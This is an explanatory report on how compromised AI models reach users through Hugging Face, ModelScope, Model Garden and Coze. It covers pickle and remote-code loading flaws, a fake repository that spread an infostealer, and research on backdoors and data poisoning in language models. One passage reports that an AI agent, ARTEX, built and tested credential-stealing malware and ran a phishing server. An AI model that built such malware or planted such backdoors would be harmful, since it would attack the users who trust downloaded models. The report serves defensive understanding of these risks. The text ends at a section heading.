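# Model hubs and AI platforms as distribution channels for compromised models

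## How models and plugins reach their users

A trained AI model is a set of files. Training a large model is expensive but copying its files costs almost nothing, so most people who run an openly published model run one that somebody else made. They get it through one of three channels. A model hub is a public site where anyone can upload and download models, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. A model catalogue is a cloud provider's list of models that customers can run on its machines. Google's is Model Garden, part of the service long known as Vertex AI. An agent platform is a service for building AI agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task and uses outside tools. ByteDance's Coze, for example, lets people build agents without writing code.

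Programmers have downloaded ready-made code from public registries for decades, and Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) observe in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that models are now distributed in a similar way. Downloading a model carries a similar risk, because the user runs something that a stranger made. A compromised model is one whose files or behaviour somebody made or altered to harm its users. A user's options for dealing with one depend on who holds the files, who can change them and how much of them the user can see.

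### What a model repository contains

A hub stores a model in a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The repository's name has the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the namespace, or the account that owns the repository. Each fixed version of the folder is a revision, identified by a long string of characters called a commit hash.

Most of the folder is the checkpoint, the saved files of a trained model. These mainly contain its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Authors save weights in several formats. Pickle, a general Python format, can run code when a program loads the file, while safetensors stores numbers and metadata but no executable code. GGUF, popular for running models on home computers, packs weights, settings and a chat template into one file.

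A model's weights can't be used without other files. A configuration file gives the dimensions of the network that the weights fit into, and a tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. Models meant for conversation also have a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation so far into the single text that the model reads. The model card is a page where the author describes the model, its uses and its licence, but nothing in the repository guarantees that the description is accurate.

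Some repositories also contain Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), which compares five hubs, attributes this to changes in model design. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe fully. Newer ones often have custom parts, such as an unusual way of marking the position of each word, that a list of settings can't capture. Developers therefore include the code with the weights so that users don't have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration.

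A competent programmer can read the configuration, the template and the Python files and work out what they do. But the programmer cannot tell from reading the weights, which are only numbers, how the model will respond to an input that nobody has tried.

### Downloading by name from a hub

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025, both nearly double the earlier figures. Siddiq and colleagues put the number of models at around 2.1 million in January 2026. By its own count, the site also hosts 1.5 million Spaces, small web applications, many of which let visitors use a model without downloading it. The chip maker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia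 confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*.

The technology company Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope in November 2022. ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) describes the organisation as neutral and non-profit. The Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) reported that it had more than 140,000 models and over 20 million users in January 2026. GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), citing Alibaba Cloud, reported 170,000 models and 25 million users by late March, up from 70,000 and 16 million nine months earlier. On these counts, ModelScope has nearly twice as many users as Hugging Face and less than a tenth of the models. However, both operators supply their own figures,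 and neither says how many of those users are active.

To run DeepSeek-R1 from Hugging Face, a user writes a few lines of Python that pass the name deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 to transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. The library finds the repository and downloads the files it needs, using the newest revision unless the user specifies another. It stores them in a cache folder on the user's disk, then builds the network from the configuration and loads the weights into it. If the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, the library can also run Python files from the repository, with the same permissions as any other Python program the user starts. ModelScope's library also handles lookup, versions and caching through a short command.

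The hub holds the published files and the user holds a copy. The members of the deepseek-ai account can change the published files, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. Siddiq and colleagues build their threat model partly on that case. They add two others:

- An attacker copies a harmless model, alters the code and uploads the result under a different account as an improved or compatible version.
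- An attacker tampers with the files on the way to the user, for instance at a mirror site, or replaces the copy in the cache. The original repository stays clean, and the altered copy can go on loading from the local disk with no network connection at all.

The hub is also the channel that lets users inspect the most. Before running anything, a user can read every text file in the repository and its history. But Siddiq and colleagues argue that a platform's reputation and a model's download count can lead users to overlook warnings. Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,156 non-test Python files from real projects in 817 public code repositories, all of which referred to models that a security database had already flagged as unsafe. They extracted the recurring patterns in the code around each reference and found none that included a step to check provenance, the record of who made a model, from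 what, and how. The sample leans towards careless developers, since it leaves out anyone who checked a model and decided not to use it, and a search for frequent patterns can miss a rare precaution.

Many models are on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. A table in the ms-swift training toolkit's documentation, *支持的模型和数据集*, lists each model's name on both hubs, and for one chat model in Alibaba's Qwen family the names are identical (Qwen/Qwen-1_8B-Chat). The model still has a separate repository on each site, and the sites have different operators. Changing one repository does not automatically change the other, so matching names suggest but do not prove that the files match.

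### Deploying from a cloud catalogue

Google's Vertex AI became part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The platform's catalogue is still called Model Garden, and Google Cloud's documentation for it still used the old name, "Vertex AI", in June. Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advertises a curated set of more than 200 models from Google and its partners. Customers can also deploy models from Hugging Face there, so that figure doesn't show how many models from unknown publishers can reach users through the platform.

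A customer opens Model Garden in the web console, filters the list by task or provider, reads the model card and, in Google's phrase, deploys the model "with just one-click". When the customer deploys an open model, Google's service starts machines, which the customer pays for by use, and loads the model inside a container, a sealed bundle of the software needed to run it. Google supplies containers, including one built around Hugging Face's serving software. The customer gets an endpoint, an address where applications send text and receive answers. Google Cloud's *Explore models* presents the platform's handling of deployment and serving as the main convenience.

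Other models come fully managed. Google Cloud offers DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model from the same company as R1, in this form. The customer sends requests to a model that is already running, without having to start a machine or load a checkpoint.

This changes who is responsible for the files. When a customer deploys a Hugging Face model through Model Garden, the author on the hub still controls what the repository contains, while Google chooses the surrounding software. The customer can inspect the repository on the hub, but this is only useful if the container uses the same revision. Google runs fully managed models itself, so the customer can judge them only by the model card, the terms of service and the model's answers. An organisation's administrators can still set a policy that allows only the models they have vetted.

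### Choosing from a menu in an agent builder

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Coze abroad in December 2023 and in China two months later, as 扣子. DoNews' *份额第一却被字节下线* illustrates its appeal with a daily news briefing. Someone who cannot program arranges steps on a canvas to search chosen sources, remove duplicates, sort the rest by subject, and have a model write the summary. They can then publish the finished agent through a channel the platform supports or add it to a company's own systems.

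The builder picks a model from those the platform offers, and the companies supplying those models can vary by market. According to *Coze (Kouzi) Product Research Report*, a personal write-up (Sentoe, 2026), Coze's international version initially used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and its Chinese version initially used ByteDance's own Doubao. Plugins reach the agent in much the same way. A plugin is a tool, usually a call to an outside service, that the builder adds to the agent without receiving the program that runs it.

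If the menu offers a DeepSeek model, the builder sees only its name. The name does not show whether the files are on ByteDance's machines or the platform passes each request to another company. It also has no commit hash, so the operator can put a newer version behind the same entry. The builder can inspect the workflow, including the instructions, the order of the steps and the output of each. DoNews notes that this helps to trace an ordinary fault, such as a missing story, to the search, the filter or the model. It helps much less with a fault designed to stay hidden during testing. People who later chat with the finished agent may not know which model or plugins it uses.

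Teams with engineers can get out of this position by running their own copy of the development platform, whose code ByteDance published in July 2025. They can then connect models of their choice, with the same means of inspection as a hub user or a cloud customer.

Coze had about 4.58 million monthly users in June 2025 and 19.3% of China's public-cloud market for agent-building platforms that year, according to outside market research cited by DoNews. 财经杂志's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026) traces its development from a no-code chatbot builder to a platform for teams of people and agents, with version 3.0 in 2026. In August ByteDance moved the Coze team into its Doubao division, as Lv (2026) reported in *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. ByteDance has also announced that it will close the current enterprise editions, the last of them on 31 December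 2027. Coze's Chinese name, 扣子, will change to TRAE 轻量版 (roughly "TRAE Lite"), after ByteDance's AI coding product, on 11 December 2026, and the Chinese service will move from coze.cn to lite.trae.cn, according to IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌 12 月 11 日起将升级为 TRAE 轻量版，纳入 TRAE 产品与生态体系* (2026). Existing functions, workspace data and API addresses will stay the same. Most existing writing about the platform, including security research, uses the name "Coze".

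### Attack code, hidden behaviour and four assurances

A compromised model can do two kinds of harm. The first comes from attack code, which a computer executes when it loads or runs the model. The code may be in a pickle file or a Python file in the repository, for example. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier cases of pickle-based models on public hubs stealing credentials or opening a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. Attack code harms the computer and whatever is on it, but the model may still answer every question correctly.

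The other kind is hidden behaviour, where the harm comes from the model's answers and loading the model may be safe. A poisoned checkpoint is a compromised model whose weights have been made harmful by training or editing. It may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a programming assistant might write sound code until a request includes a certain phrase, and then write code with a security flaw.

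Security tools do not always classify threats in the same way. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used, from the security company Protect AI, had 16,977 flagged models in January 2026. It sorts threats into three categories: code that runs when a program unpacks the file, unsafe operations that run while the model is working, and backdoors. It defines a backdoor as a hidden change to the architecture (the layout of the computation) that produces manipulated output when a trigger appears. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights without changing the architecture, so a report of "no backdoor found" may not rule out that kind.

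The distribution channel determines where a model's attack code runs. If the model is downloaded from a hub, the code runs on the user's own machine. If it is deployed from a cloud catalogue, the code runs in a container on rented machines, and if it is fully managed, the provider has to deal with the code. Hidden behaviour is the same in every channel, because the same weights give the same answers wherever they run. It can do more damage in an agent than in a chat window, since the agent may act on the model's output through its plugins.

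A user who wants to rely on somebody else's model might ask for four assurances:

- the right author: the model comes from the person or organisation whose name it bears;
- unaltered files: what the user runs is, byte for byte, what that author published;
- no attack code: nothing in the files will attack the machine that loads or runs them;
- no hidden behaviour: the model has no harmful responses that somebody planted in it.

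None of these assurances guarantees the next. If a thief uploads a new version of DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own account, the namespace is genuine and the files reach the user unchanged, but DeepSeek did not make them. A stranger's re-upload under another account may be a perfect copy of the original. The third assurance does not cover every danger in the code because, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, some authors publish unsafe code out of ignorance, and an attacker can exploit it later. The fourth can fail even when the other three hold and the author is honest, for instance if the author trained the model on open-web text in which somebody else had planted examples.

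## Code that runs when a model is loaded

Attack code usually gets its chance to run when a program loads the model. In Hugging Face's transformers library, a function called from_pretrained does the loading, in four steps:

1. It downloads config.json, the repository's configuration file, to find out which kind of network to build.
2. It looks for the Python code that defines this kind of network. Transformers includes the code for common designs. Unusual designs depend on Python files from the author, which the library should run only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code.
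3. It builds the network, which now has the right shape but not yet its trained weights.
4. It opens the weight files and copies their numbers into the network. If the files are in pickle format, opening them can run code.

The user loads the tokenizer with a similar call, and it can also come with Python files. An author's code can therefore run at the second or fourth step. Programming mistakes have also let attackers exploit the first step, which should be harmless because config.json is only text. Instead of relying on from_pretrained, some attackers use the model card to tell users to run a script.

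### Why opening a pickle file can call a function

Machine-learning programmers adopted pickle because it can save almost any Python object. Some objects are hard to store as plain data because a program has to build them in a particular way, so pickle stores instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can make the loader call a named function with specified arguments. A programmer chooses the function by writing a `__reduce__` method, which Python calls when it saves the object.

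Ordinary weight files routinely use this feature. Hugging Face's file list for moyix's demonstration repository, *evil-model-demo*, shows the three names that the loader must import to read the pickle file. A model's weights need all three. One is a function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, that reassembles a tensor (a grid of numbers) from stored values. The other two are a container for low-precision numbers and a kind of dictionary that keeps its entries in order.

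Python's standard loader calls any function named in the file, without checking whether it has anything to do with neural networks. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the loader will call it while opening the file, before anyone uses the model. If the file also contains genuine weights, the model works normally afterwards and the user has no reason to be suspicious.

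Researchers have been finding such files on hubs for years. MalHug's developers ran the 2024 detection system for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside the Chinese company Ant Group. They checked the model files and dataset-loading scripts of more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. That is fewer than one model in 7,000, although the count excludes anything MalHug missed.

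### What safer formats and loaders remove

A safetensors file consists of a header, which gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. Nothing in the format makes the loader call a function, so loading the weights amounts to copying them into memory. This prevents the weight file from running code, but a repository with safetensors weights may still include a harmful Python file. The format also does not prevent hidden behaviour in the model, because a poisoned checkpoint's weights are ordinary numbers.

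PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted the loader. With the weights_only setting on, which has been the default since version 2.6, PyTorch reads the file with a restricted unpickler, a loader that accepts only approved contents. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) write in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that it allows tensors and basic types, such as numbers and text, and prevents the file from importing anything else during loading. With this restriction, PyTorch can no longer restore a whole model from the file. Users have to get the network's code elsewhere, and for an unusual design the source may be the same unknown uploader's repository. Users also lose the protection if they turn the setting off to load an old file.

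A fixed list of approved contents can also block harmless models, because many machine-learning libraries save their own types of object that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a research tool from 2025, makes a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs during loading, then replaces Python's usual pickle loader and blocks every other call. An attacker can no longer simply name a function that runs system commands, and must instead do damage using only the permitted functions, which is harder. If the analysis misses something that a harmless model needs, that model won't load.

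Digregorio and colleagues tested a kind of loader that restores a complete model from a single file and is still described as secure. Keras, another machine-learning framework, has one. Its current format is a ZIP archive in which a JSON file describes the network's layers. Model developers can also include a Lambda layer, which wraps their own Python expression, so the saved file may contain executable code. Keras's "safe mode", which is on by default, refuses to load such code.

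Digregorio and colleagues examined the loading code of such frameworks and hubs and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. They included the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. The JSON file contains only data, but the loader turns its entries into working Python objects, and a mistake in that step can let an entry do more than the developers intended. The flaws are in loaders that rebuild complete models, so they aren't evidence against safetensors, which leaves rebuilding the model to other code.

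The same paper covers two other designs whose added security has drawbacks. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, describes the computation using a limited set of predefined operations. That leaves little room for an author's own code, but many models from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, can't be converted to it. Skops, a Hugging Face format for scikit-learn models, requires the user to approve any object type that isn't already trusted before it loads the model. The protection then depends on how well the user judges an unfamiliar name. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that security-oriented wording in documentation strongly influenced how safe they felt.

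### Python files and trust_remote_code

Once the weight file can no longer run code, the obvious remaining place for malicious code is a Python file in the repository. An `auto_map` entry in `config.json` links the transformers library's general-purpose classes to classes in the author's files, so the library uses the author's definition of the network instead of a built-in one. If the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads the file and imports it.

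Python executes a file as it imports it, so attack code at the top of the file runs even if the model never uses it, and before the library has read any weights. The attack code can, for example, read saved passwords or send files over the network. The option allows the author to include any code, not just code that defines a network, so a user who accepts the files to get a new way of marking word positions also accepts everything else in them.

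A user can read the files and then pin the revision, which means requesting a specific commit hash instead of the newest version. Pinning protects the user from later changes to the code by the author or someone who has stolen the author's password, but it doesn't make unread code safe.

Leaving the option off should keep a model author's Python files from running, but in 2026 several reports described software that failed to enforce this setting. One flaw, CVE-2026-4372, was in transformers itself. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, the library copied settings from config.json onto its internal objects without excluding private ones. One private setting determined which code the library used for attention, the part of the network that relates the words of a text to one another. An attacker could set it to their own repository,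 and the library would download and run the Python code there.

Mondoo's *CVE 2026 4372* lists every version of transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Underhill's (2026) *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* adds that the attack works only if the optional kernels package is present, so fewer users were exposed than the list of versions suggests. Carefully reading the repository's Python files would not have protected exposed users, because the harmful code was in a different repository.

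Other programs that load models have had the same sort of problem:

- vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, followed an auto_map entry in one model family's configuration without checking whether the user had allowed remote code, according to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*. The entry could also lead to another repository.
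- Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, as Mascellino reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026).
- A transformers function for converting checkpoints used text supplied from outside to run Python code without checking it properly. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) notes that the victim has to convert a malicious checkpoint, so merely loading one would not trigger the flaw.

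*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had already identified configuration files as something to check for attacks. A vulnerability report shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out. Developers can fix this kind of flaw with an update, but an update can't protect a user who turns on trust_remote_code for a malicious repository, because the user has told the library to run the repository's code.

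### How common custom code is, and what it contains

Siddiq and colleagues searched five hubs for repositories with custom loading code. They counted a repository if it had Hugging Face's custom_code tag or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
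| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The ModelScope total roughly matches the site's size in mid-2025. The site has since more than doubled, so its share may have changed. The two smallest hubs are curated collections in which every model comes with code. Most users of the large hubs never need trust_remote_code, but some of the best-known models require it, including DeepSeek-R1. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the custom-code models generate text.

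Custom code also spreads when people adapt a popular model. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the 2025 surges to the releases of DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, after which thousands of people uploaded variants. The evidence for this is mainly that the dates coincide. Each variant that copies the original's code also copies its mistakes, and gives attackers another plausible name to imitate.

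The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. Repositories contain many scripts that aren't used when a model is loaded, so they traced which files a loading call could reach. That reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They ran four tools on these that examine code without running it. Three search for risky programming patterns, and the fourth, YARA, compares files with known signatures, many of them taken from malware.

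| Tool | Hugging Face | OpenCSG | ModelScope | Most frequent finding on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | 31.92% | 6.73% | "assert" statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | 4.54% | 15.94% | the NumPy library inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | 0.50% | 5.04% | secrets compared in a way that timing might reveal (98%) |
| YARA | 6.98% | 0.39% | 6.26% | signature of a 3D drawing format (83%) |

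The percentages for each hub are the share of custom-code repositories in which the tool found anything at all, so they are not rates of attack. Most findings from the first three tools are code smells, patterns that suggest careless or fragile programming. For example, more than three-quarters of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face are assert statements, which stop a program when a condition is false. Programmers use them constantly, and these findings are of low severity.

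Some of the other alerts may come from confusion over the word "token". Bandit reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, and CodeQL reported 34,132 places where an attacker might learn a secret by timing a comparison. In web software, a token is often a secret that works like a password, but language model code constantly compares tokens that are pieces of text. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the CodeQL alerts as a sign of weak security habits, but tools written for web software could easily mistake these pieces of text for secrets.

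The YARA results are the least alarming, although they look the worst at first. On Hugging Face, 82.54% of the matches were for the signature of JT, a format for 3D engineering drawings. Signatures connected with virtual machines were the next most common. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to see whether a researcher is watching it, but Siddiq and colleagues treat these matches as traces of particular files or environments, not as confirmed malicious behaviour.

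A smaller group of findings deserves more attention. On Hugging Face, Semgrep flagged the use of pickle in PyTorch code 1,557 times and the use of eval, a Python function that executes text as code, 494 times. An outsider who controls the input to either one could exploit it, though neither is an attack in itself. Bandit also found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub. Such code can fetch a second repository while loading the first, so a user who has checked and pinned one model may still receive unchecked files from another.

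The study measures how many repositories require users to trust their code and how carefully their developers write it, not how many repositories are malicious. The tools flag much harmless code, and an attacker can write a harmful file that matches none of their rules. Tracing which files can run is also imperfect, since a Python program's imports can be set at runtime.

### What developers think the option does

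Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions to learn how users understand trust_remote_code and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, trust_repo. Nearly all the discussions were on GitHub, and the rest were on Hugging Face's forum and Stack Overflow.

Many users assumed that trust_remote_code only lets the library read a model's metadata, which would give them no reason to check the Python files first. Others confused the option with pinning a revision and thought that setting one also set the other. The two settings are independent, so a user can pin a revision and refuse its code, or accept whatever code the author publishes next without pinning a revision. Some users also expected the option to work the same way for every kind of model and in every library.

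Many developers understood the danger. Some wrote about malicious contributors or their employer's security rules, and some were taking part in model rankings that forbid remote code. To avoid the option that allows remote code, they copied repositories and edited the files by hand, or patched the library. This can work, but they have to maintain the altered copy and may miss later security fixes. Others asked the maintainers of transformers to build a model's code into the library, so users would be trusting the library's reviewers instead of an unknown author.

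The researchers searched for discussions that mentioned the option by name, so they mostly found people who had run into a problem with it. The results show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are among all users. They still help explain why a warning might fail. A developer whose model won't load sees an error message that names an option, turns that option on and finds that the model works.

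### Scripts that the model card tells users to run

The simplest way for an attacker to run code on a user's machine is to ask the user to run it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared with a nearly identical model card. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the repository instructed users to download it and run a script, supposedly to install the necessary software and start the model. On Windows machines the script installed an infostealer, a program that collects browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and similar data.

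The script began by reading a command to run from a public website where anyone can post text. It did not contain the infostealer itself, so the attackers could change what victims received without changing the repository. Pinning a revision would have kept the script the same, but the attackers could still have changed the rest of the attack. Safetensors or a restricted unpickler would not have helped either, because the user ran the script directly.

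The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer, which identified the attack on 7 May, believes that the attackers inflated both figures. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of victims, though the high ranking would have made the repository look trustworthy. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a similar script and names based on Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models. It advised anyone who had run the script to treat the whole machine as compromised and to wipe it before logging in to anything from it, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

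A later campaign had even less to do with models, since nobody had to load one for the attack to work. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, attackers created at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces in November 2026 to advertise tools for the game Roblox. Links led visitors through GitHub to an outside page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed an infostealer. The attackers used the hub for its reputation and its web pages.

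### An AI agent that published credential stealers

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a malicious repository that combined several of these routes. A new account had published the repository, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, that day. Its name suggests an improved version of a small Meta model, but it held a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

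The model's config.json used auto_map to direct the transformers library to the attacker's Python files. Two pickle files contained the same attack code, and the chat template contained a separate attempt to run code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked the pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the attempt in the template. The Python files would still run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code.

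The program searched for passwords and access keys in the settings of the machine that loaded the model. In a company, that machine is often a server with access to other systems. The program then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses might not stop this, because a server that loads models usually already has permission to contact Hugging Face.

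The program first ran on the machine that had made it, fourteen seconds after the upload. The stolen data it sent to Hugging Face included an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the repository. The agent was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller, and the same data showed that it was also running a phishing server. JFrog did not identify who had given it the job. About two weeks earlier, the security company Check Point had described how criminals use ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates (Ofonagoro, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, 2026).

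The agent's account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how the library loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another, mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights at all. The repository had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The attack did not need weights, because the Python files run before the library loads them. Criminals without an AI agent have also offered empty models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on a wave of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

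Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the ARTEX account's repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no evidence that the program had sent back data from a real victim. The case is therefore of little use for estimating how many people such an attack would affect. It does show that an agent could publish a second version within hours, without the part that scanners look for. ThreatRoundup recommends reading a repository's Python files before turning on trust_remote_code, and then pinning the revision. For servers that load models, it also suggests allowing downloads from Hugging Face but blocking uploads, which would have stopped this program from sending out any data it stole.

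## Backdoors trained into model weights

A user can refuse a repository's Python files, load only safetensors weights, block the server from sending anything out, and still end up with a model that has a backdoor in its weights.

The formal definition of a backdoor compares two models. Let f be a model without the backdoor, g the same model with it, x any ordinary input, t the trigger and y* the output the attacker wants. Then:

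- without the trigger, g(x) is the same as f(x), or close to it;
- with the trigger, g(x + t) = y*.

The output the attacker wants, y*, can be a fixed sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws. To cover both, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines the backdoor through probabilities, with the model drawing its answers from one distribution when the trigger is present and from another when it is absent.

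Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target output y*, and its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that get a normal answer. An attacker wants both close to 100%. Clean accuracy matters because users would soon notice a backdoor that fired on ordinary inputs.

A trigger can be a date or a pair of phrases as well as a single strange word. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out the user's credentials only when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, covers backdoors that activate only when two phrases are present, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message.

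### Three routes into the weights

The first route is poisoned training data. An attacker without access to the model writes documents that pair the trigger with the desired output and gets them into the text a developer collects for training, for instance by publishing them on the web.

The second route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The attacker downloads a reputable model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear did the training step in July 2026 in about an hour for under $100. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an outsider run commands on the machine running it.

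An attacker can also edit the weights directly, by calculating which numbers to change. The best-known early case is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security edited one fact in an open model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a lookalike name. This kind of editing used to require an expert. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model did the whole job from a plain-text description in 16.5 minutes, for $1.74, on one consumer graphics card. The experiments covered three small models of up to about 3 billion weights. The attack succeeded up to 99.2% of the time on the kind of text the edit was designed for and up to 97.6% of the time on other text. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also found that general-purpose language models could insert backdoors into several types of network while largely preserving normal performance.

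A safe file format doesn't help against any of these routes, since safetensors delivers the weights exactly as the uploader saved them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that no scanner can tell a backdoor from any other ability of the model until the trigger appears, but recent detection results, described below, suggest that this claim is too strong.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

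In a joint study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether large models are harder to poison (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed they were, because they measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Large models train on more text, so by that measure an attacker would have to plant proportionally more documents.

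The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and repeated every combination three times with different random seeds.

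Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest one.

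Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

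The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. The models in the main experiment also had not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

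*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both gaps. The researchers poisoned only the initial training text of a model with 4 billion weights, then used harmless post-training to turn it into an agent. When the trigger was an ordinary string, the agent carried out the attacker's action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tests. The figure was 10.5% for a rare string that an attacker would have to inject, and 0.0% for clean prompts. However, the poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The experiment shows that a backdoor for harmful actions can survive normal post-training, but it doesn't show that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one.

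Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* showed in 2024 that standard safety training could leave a fine-tuned backdoor in place. Some newer methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal calculations. It removed backdoors more effectively in the tested models and did not require knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning a downloaded model for one's own purposes may not have the same effect.

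### Models that misbehave only after compression

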